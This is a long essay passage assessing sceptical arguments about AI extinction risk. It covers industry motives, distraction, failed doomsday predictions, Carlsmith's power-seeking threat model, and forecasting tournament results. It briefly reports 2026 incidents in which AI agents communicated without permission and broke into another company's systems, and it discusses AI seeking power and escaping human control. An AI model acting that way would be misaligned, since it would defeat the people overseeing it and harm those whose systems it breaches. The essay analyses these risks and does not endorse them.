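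Stricter rules may follow. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters in November's congressional elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks for the most advanced models. But Trump prefers to let AI companies police themselves. To pass a law, the Democrats who take over Congress in January will need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

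Sceptics can fairly point out that aviation safety laws also took time to develop. The known failures in 2026 were small, which met the second of the four conditions, but the other three were only partly met. That is a reasonable start if the next few failures are no worse, but sceptics who rely on gradual correction still have to explain why they won't be worse.

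## Whether the warnings should be distrusted

Some sceptics focus on the people who issue the warnings rather than on the machines. They suspect that these people have something to gain, complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and point out that people have wrongly predicted doom before. These arguments were widespread in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

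Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than in the press, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Another employee, Samuel Marks, said that senior staff are generally the most worried (TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days.

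Coxon's claim was narrower than many headlines suggested. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

### What the companies might gain

Companies could profit from calling their own products dangerous in several ways. Investors and customers may conclude that a machine able to destroy civilisation must also be good at ordinary office work. Newspapers that write about extinction have less room to cover copyright and water use. A frightened government may pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a polemic against regulation, accuses Anthropic of using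 fear to promote its stock market listing and shut out smaller rivals. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that AI companies want to slow down because they can no longer afford the race.

Marx doubts that the AI industry is the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks that alarm can work as marketing even if no one intends it to.

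Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all the stories that attribute the warnings to corporate motives clearly false. He points out that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried, including many of the academics who answer surveys. Yoshua Bengio never worked for a major AI company. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

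Alexander also shows that some company leaders gave the same warnings long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and about eight years before his company, Anthropic, existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate.

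Finally, Alexander thinks that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September support him. Members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, and one poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. But it would be less odd than it seems, since a company may want measured warnings from its chief executive but not alarming ones from its engineers.

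Alexander's evidence is very good against the claim that the warnings are insincere, but weaker against the claim that they are biased. People who consider language models a dead end are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, so its staff will tend to believe in the technology's power before they have seen anything confidential. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random. A sincere person may also favour a policy partly because it suits his employer. Amodei's fears in 2013 are not evidence of whether a rule he proposes in 2026 would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, so legislators have to examine each proposal for that separately.

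### How much a motive matters

A motive reduces the value of testimony when it makes the speaker likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is dangerous. A disinterested engineer would warn about it nine times in ten if it were dangerous and three times in ten if it were safe, so the engineer's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. A salesman who profits from fear would also warn nine times in ten if the system were dangerous, but eight times in ten if it were safe, so his warning should raise the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

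In this example, even the salesman's warning does not bring the estimate below 10 per cent. If his testimony is worthless, the listener should return to the estimate he held before hearing it. Distrusting a warning can therefore remove a reason to believe in the danger, but it is not evidence of safety.

The same reasoning gives extra weight to people who speak against their own interests. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, but by Coxon's own account, reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees receive their first shares after six. He gave up shares he could have expected to receive, and he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That makes him a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but not to whether they are right. When CNN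 asked him how AI could cause extinction, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public, and Ball complains that no inside knowledge was involved.

Emily Bender objects to how the press decides who counts as an expert. Prospect quotes her as saying that responding to the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise, and Ball observes in the same article that journalists marvel at people in the industry and put their critics in a "sceptics box". Her objection is reasonable, because experience with neural networks helps a person judge what the next model may do, but an epidemiologist is better placed to judge whether a disease could kill everyone. Sceptics' expertise is limited in the same way. A linguist has no special authority on computer security, and the Breakthrough Journal essay openly disclaims any on AI.

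A motive matters least when the speaker offers an argument that others can check. Anyone can work through the example of the coffee robot and its off switch without knowing who pays Stuart Russell. Where an idea came from also does not settle whether it is true. This applies to Ball, who traces the fear of rebellious machines through *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, and to Schank, who blamed films. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, answers the Anthropic employees more usefully by arguing that their company and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence, which would make the employees wrong even if they are honest.

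### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

The complaint about distraction is older than the Coxon affair. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that governments writing rules for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology they already have.

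Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

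The frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment instead found a small rise that could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, though it is a reason to read the paper's title with some caution. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion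 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, participants in a questionnaire can rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to hear about extinction, so they would have to compare budgets, hearings and laws over time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

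Swoboda and colleagues looked for such effects on institutions in January 2025. They divided the complaint into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

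These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others discuss extinction, but not how many more laws on present harms would have passed without that discussion. The vetoed bill also took up legislators' time. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the pause in 2023. That is a reason to check whether the examples are typical, but not to ignore them.

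Opinion polls fit the experiments reasonably well. After Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but 80 per cent expected it to cause widespread job losses. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, also found that near-term harms such as unemployment concern people more than extinction does.

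Ball thinks the language of the reports on Hugging Face distracts readers in a different way, by describing AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" and drawing attention away from the company that ran them. Such language could well help a company avoid blame, though it did not prevent California from suing OpenAI.

Even proof that the warnings distract legislators would not show that extinction is unlikely. If the risk were high, legislators would be right to spend much of their time on it, so anyone who calls that time wasted must already have another reason to think the risk is low.

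### The record of doomsday

Many earlier predictions of disaster have failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer because harvests grew faster than the population. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive within ten years, but all five got cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Before 2000, many people expected power cuts and worse because old programs stored only the last two digits of each year and might mistake 2000 for 1900, but there was very little disruption.

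Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* treats the number of apocalyptic predictions as a sign that something other than evidence produces them. According to the essay, popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began after the First World War and has since centred on bombs, pollution, overpopulation and the climate. The essay accepts that each prediction must still be judged on its own reasoning.

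This is an argument from a reference class, a group of similar cases whose past results serve as a guide to the next one. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace gives an idea of what the record can support. If *n* predictions have failed and none has come true, the chance that the next one comes true is

1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, twenty failed warnings in a row give the next one about a 4.5 per cent chance of coming true, and a hundred give it about 1 per cent. The rule assumes no prior knowledge, so a sceptic may reasonably start with a lower figure. But the record of failed warnings alone is a poor basis for calling the risk one in a million. The estimate also depends heavily on which class AI is placed in. AI belongs among the technologies that people said would end the world, but also among the products whose makers privately considered them dangerous, such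 as cigarettes.

Another difficulty is that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Suppose humanity had faced twenty dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would have survived all of them about one time in eight, and the survivors would then have seen twenty predictions fail. Some philosophers answer that survival is still evidence that the dangers were small, because small dangers make survival more likely. The objection also applies only to extinction. Plenty of people would have been alive to record a famine or a collapse of computer systems, so the failure of those predictions does count as evidence that people exaggerate.

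People have also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer is now recovering. But a failed prediction does not always mean that the warning worked. Ehrlich's book did not cause the improvement in harvests, which was already under way. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on the year-2000 problem and certainly fixed many faults, but countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. Nobody will be able to compare countries in this way for superintelligence, because a disaster in one country would spread to others.

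A mistaken prediction that the world will end can also be right that a catastrophe is coming. Palladium recounts that writers between the world wars expected new weapons to destroy civilisation, and that some foresaw the bombing of cities. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, though it did not destroy civilisation.

The warnings about AI have not yet failed in the way Ehrlich's did. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls hearing them in San Francisco, London and Oxford more than a decade ago and not believing them. But most of those warnings were about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Coxon's warning does have a date, but he said only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade.

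### The price of a false alarm

Some critics care less about whether the danger is real than about what frightened people will do. Their argument doesn't depend on the risk being low, because even someone who thinks it is high can oppose a policy that would make it worse. Believing the risk is low also doesn't rule out supporting a modest precaution.

Suppose that a policy costs *C*, and removes a share *r* of a risk with probability *p* and loss *L*. It is worth adopting if

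p × r × L > C

Suppose a one-year delay in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if medicines invented by AI would have saved 5 per cent of them, three million people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people at stake, the delay would save more lives than it loses if the risk of extinction is above about 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and counting future generations would lower the threshold. But the example shows that calling the risk "only" 1 per cent is not by itself a reason to oppose the delay. A sceptic could argue instead that the delay would barely reduce the risk or would even increase it, for example because less careful developers would use the year to take the lead.

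Lost medical benefits are the largest harm in this calculation, and Nick Bostrom takes them very seriously. He told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", which any really great future must sooner or later pass through. Few sceptics can use this argument against delay, however. If AI is an ordinary tool and faster thinking does not speed up clinical trials, a year's delay will not lead to millions of deaths. Ball mocks the prediction that AI will eliminate all disease in about a decade, so he can hardly count those cures among the benefits lost through caution. Delaying the most powerful general models also need not delay specialised ones such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes.

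Sceptics are more credible when they argue that the warnings could lead to bad laws. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that rushed regulation is bad, and that existing laws with some changes are adequate because AI has separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He claims the support of both President Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden. But in the post he quotes, Khan wants governments to enforce existing laws alongside any new ones. Existing law also works largely by punishing companies after they cause damage, which is little help if the damage is too large for any company to pay for.

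New Humanist raises the concern that fear of AI could weaken democracy, because frightened governments reach for emergency powers and often keep them after the fear has passed. The magazine notes that neither Britain nor the United States created its AI safety institute through legislation, and that the European Union's AI Act has no clause that makes it expire unless renewed. These are good reasons to debate AI laws in public and give them an end date, but not to go without laws, since a government that has prepared nothing is more likely to improvise in an emergency.

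Alarm may also make people give up. Forlini complains that Coxon left the public anxious and without anything to do. So far, though, voters and politicians have mostly responded by demanding action. Alarm may also lead a few people to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about the existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The campaign group PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack.

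The possibility of a false alarm is a much stronger argument against some measures than others. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a law that makes companies report every escaped AI agent will have created some unnecessary paperwork, while a permanent ban on superintelligence may have deprived society of large benefits.

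## How sceptics arrive at very low probabilities

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends partly on how likely the danger is, and published estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun considers human extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist. Scott Alexander has put the probability at between one in five and one in three, which Pinker notes is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. People often state such numbers without showing how they got them, so it helps to begin with a calculation that someone has published in full.

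### Six steps to 5 per cent

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that people will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His estimate concerns agents that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that understand what they could do with power if they had it. He split his argument into six steps and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of these numbers. The table compares his numbers with those of an invented sceptic.

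| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Carlsmith's number divided by the sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such agents at an affordable price | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3. Agents that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 20% | 3.3 |
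| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.05% | about 114 |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He doubts step 2 a little because collections of specialised systems might do the work without agents, much as Drexler predicted. He expects it to be very hard to build an agent that would never seek power, but is less sure how hard it will be to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. He thinks tests would expose many faults, and fear of lawsuits and regulation would discourage reckless releases. At step 4 he expects smaller failures to give warning, but the less responsible developers to go ahead anyway. He thinks people might well recover control after $1 trillion of damage, since that is only about six times the cost of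 Hurricane Katrina.

The sceptic's numbers are not extreme. He gives the agents a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and none of his estimates is more than about four times lower than Carlsmith's. His final answer is still more than a hundred times lower, because the differences multiply. Most of the gap comes from steps 3, 4 and 5, which together contribute a factor of 52, while the other three contribute little more than a factor of two. Cutting only Carlsmith's first number, to 50 per cent, would still leave a 4 per cent risk. To get a very low estimate, a sceptic has to be confident that developers will make these agents behave, or that people will contain the ones that don't.

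LeCun's comparison requires a good deal more confidence than this. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. A sceptic could get that number from six steps only by giving every one of them a 10 per cent chance, including the step that says the agents will be possible at all. (LeCun may have had smaller asteroids in mind.)

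Carlsmith considers his own estimate unstable. When he used the lowest and highest numbers he found plausible, the overall probability ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he said it had risen to more than 10 per cent. He also worried that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already share his concern.

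In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps. Their median estimates were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They thought capable agents would probably be built and would be hard to align, but that people would limit the damage. The last number is partly a moral judgement, because it depends on how bad a future controlled by machines would be.

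### Why a chain can mislead

Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps gives 0.2 per cent. But when they estimated the probability of all six steps together, the median was 1 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. The difference also fits a common complaint that long chains of estimates tend to come out too low.

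One reason sceptics arrive at very low probabilities is that, when judging the later steps, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose three steps all depend on whether AI systems are hard to align, which is as likely as not. Each step has an 80 per cent chance if they are and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. A forecaster who uses the average, 45 per cent, at every step gets 9 per cent for all three. The correct answer is about 26 per cent, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard and the remaining steps are more likely.

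People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 80 per cent can give a six-step argument at most 26 per cent and a ten-step argument at most 11 per cent, whatever the evidence. An author can therefore lower the final probability just by splitting the same argument into more steps.

Nate Soares has objected that it may be more natural to assume that catastrophe follows if any one of several things goes wrong. Suppose people survive only if developers learn to align AI, every important company uses the method, and governments stop anyone who does not. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of survival is only 51 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities lowers the estimate for survival here, much as it lowers the estimate for disaster in Carlsmith's argument.

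Carlsmith acknowledges these biases. He answers that a short argument can leave out steps that a long one includes, and that some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he reduced his argument to three steps, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The check is weak, as he admits, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

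Pinker draws the opposite lesson from long chains. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complains that people who fear AI pile one dubious assumption on another, and that the result "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". He is right that a conclusion that needs six doubtful claims is less likely than any one of them. But ignorance about a claim is not a reason to give it a low probability. Someone who knows nothing about the six steps, and so puts each at 50 per cent, gets 1.6 per cent, about 35 times the invented sceptic's answer. The sceptic needs positive reasons for his low numbers at steps 3, 4 and 5.

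A single chain also omits other routes to disaster. Carlsmith notes that someone might deploy a dangerous agent by accident, or that a system might seek power without fitting his description. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do terrible damage without seeking power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, points out that an author can shrink an estimate by defining the category narrowly, which may leave readers feeling safer than they should.

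These omissions matter much more to the sceptic than to Carlsmith. Adding a percentage point or two does not greatly change an estimate of 5 per cent. But if the sceptic thinks there is even a 0.5 per cent chance that people will deliberately use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, that route alone is about eleven times as likely as his whole chain, and he can no longer put the total risk from AI at 0.05 per cent.

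### The tournament of 2022

The best-known low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and similar dangers. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the survival of at most a few thousand people.

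The medians for AI below come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and the medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
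| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their probability of extinction by AI before 2030 as one in a million.

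Hardly any of the participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about distant events because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts against the high estimates, but the superforecasters did not change their minds either, so the same explanation may apply to them.

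The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. Sceptics could take this as a sign of good judgement, but people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a forecaster with common opinions will guess well without being especially perceptive.

The two groups also differed in their links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is widespread. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, according to the institute's figures quoted in comments on its announcement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Several participants remember little real debate. One recalls spending 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had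 forgotten the details. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the short-term forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of these questions were about AI's results on tests, and both groups underestimated how well AI would do. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7 per cent chance and the experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

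Over all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that whatever was happening would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The tournament's record so far therefore gives little reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100.

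The mistakes about AI do bear on one part of the superforecasters' reasoning. In 2022 they put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent, but raised it to over 1.5 per cent when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A single forecaster could consistently hold both estimates only if he gave such an arrival less than a one in four chance. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 if it came this century at all. The definitions and some of the forecasters had changed since 2022. But a superforecaster who now expects AGI well before 2070 can't keep the estimate of 0.38 per cent unless something else has since reassured him.

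### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31.

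Sceptical and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, while the worried participants' median fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. The sceptics' arguments did not necessarily cause that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

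Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

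The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent. One of the more informative questions could move him up to 3.4 per cent if the event happened, or down to 0.4 per cent if it didn't.

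The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would affect their views. Several incidents in 2026 come much closer to such demonstrations than anything available in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated without permission and broke into another company's systems, though they did not set up lasting copies of themselves outside OpenAI's control. Sceptics who asked for such evidence should have raised their estimates somewhat, but by their own standard they need not have raised them to anywhere near 20 per cent.

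The groups' forecasts were much closer when they looked further ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median worried participant 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people rating their well-being below four out of ten on average. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) treats this as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The sceptics also expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future, but their median date was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group.

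This is less of an agreement than it appears, because the thousand-year question includes harms well short of an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over the period, about 2.3 per cent would fall before 2100. They gave only 0.12 per cent to an existential catastrophe by then, so they must expect most of the harm to come later or to be less severe. Because they still give such harms a 30 per cent chance over a thousand years, their forecasts support only the claim that AI is safe in the coming decades, not that it is safe in general. That narrower claim depends on their forecast of when AI will become powerful enough to replace people.

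### What AI researchers answer

In a much larger survey for the organisation AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at leading AI conferences, most of them academics. They collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

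In an earlier survey, from 2023, the median was 5 per cent for the next hundred years, according to New Humanist. The rise may reflect growing worry, but small changes in wording can change the answers, so two surveys are poor evidence of a trend. The later survey also predates the incidents of 2026. Alexander supposes that the numbers would be higher now, which is plausible but only a guess.

These results count against the claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the risk is 10 per cent. Most AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting, and few of them study how governments respond to emergencies or what it would take to kill eight billion people. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent covers extinction but not a permanent loss of power, so some of the gap between the groups comes from their answering different questions.

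### Objections to any number

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, doubt that anyone has a sound basis for these probabilities. A car insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no comparable theory of how it would happen, so any estimate is a personal judgement expressed as a percentage.

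A good record on other questions does not solve this problem. Forecasters often score one another by the square of the error. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gave it 0.01 per cent loses almost nothing. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one forecaster thought the event a hundred times as likely as the other did. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within two years, so it is little evidence that they can tell a 0.1 per cent risk by 2100 from a 5 per cent one.

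The tournament provided an example of how heavily estimates of tiny probabilities can depend on the answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee said the size of the effect surprised everyone, but expected experts and superforecasters to be much less susceptible. That is likely, though even a thousandth of the effect would be as large as many of the disagreements in this debate.

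Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who studied how AI might cause extinction, considers such estimates "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, the Los Angeles Times reports. He says they all rely on important, untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Carlsmith's table fits this description quite well, since no experiment could measure the chance that damage of $1 trillion will grow into the loss of all human power. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as how often agents exceed their instructions or how quickly companies notice, and the results should affect the numbers at steps 3 and 4.

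If the numbers are worthless, sceptics lose theirs too. A person who says that nobody can estimate the risk is not entitled to add that it is negligible. In fact, doubt about the reasoning usually raises a very low estimate. Suppose the invented sceptic admits a 10 per cent chance that he has misjudged the whole subject and that Carlsmith's 5 per cent is right. His estimate then becomes

0.9 × 0.045% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.54%

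which is twelve times what it was. If Carlsmith makes the same concession to the sceptic, his estimate falls only from 5 per cent to about 4.5. People who want to defend a number far below 1 per cent therefore need to be very confident in their reasoning as well as in their conclusion.

People who decline to give a number also still have to decide what to do. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. A government that rejects a rule because nobody knows the risk has in effect judged that the rule's likely benefits are smaller than its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some policies make sense over a wide range of probabilities, which is one of the attractions of resilience. This is a good way to choose policies without relying on one number, but it still requires some idea of the range, because a policy that makes sense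 from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent may waste money at one in a million.

### When the difference matters

Suppose a precaution would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. On average, it would save four million lives if the risk is 5 per cent and 80,000 if the risk is 0.1 per cent. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, these benefits are worth $4 trillion and $80 billion. The table shows the implications for precautions with different costs.

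| Cost of the precaution | Risk at which it breaks even | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| $8 trillion | 10% | No | No |

So people whose estimates differ by a factor of fifty should agree to fund the cheapest measure, perhaps a programme of outside audits and compulsory incident reports, and to reject the most expensive one. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost between $80 billion and $4 trillion, such as strict limits on the training of new models. The invented sceptic, at about 0.05 per cent, would still pay for the $8 billion programme. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would not, because the expected benefit would be only $80 million.

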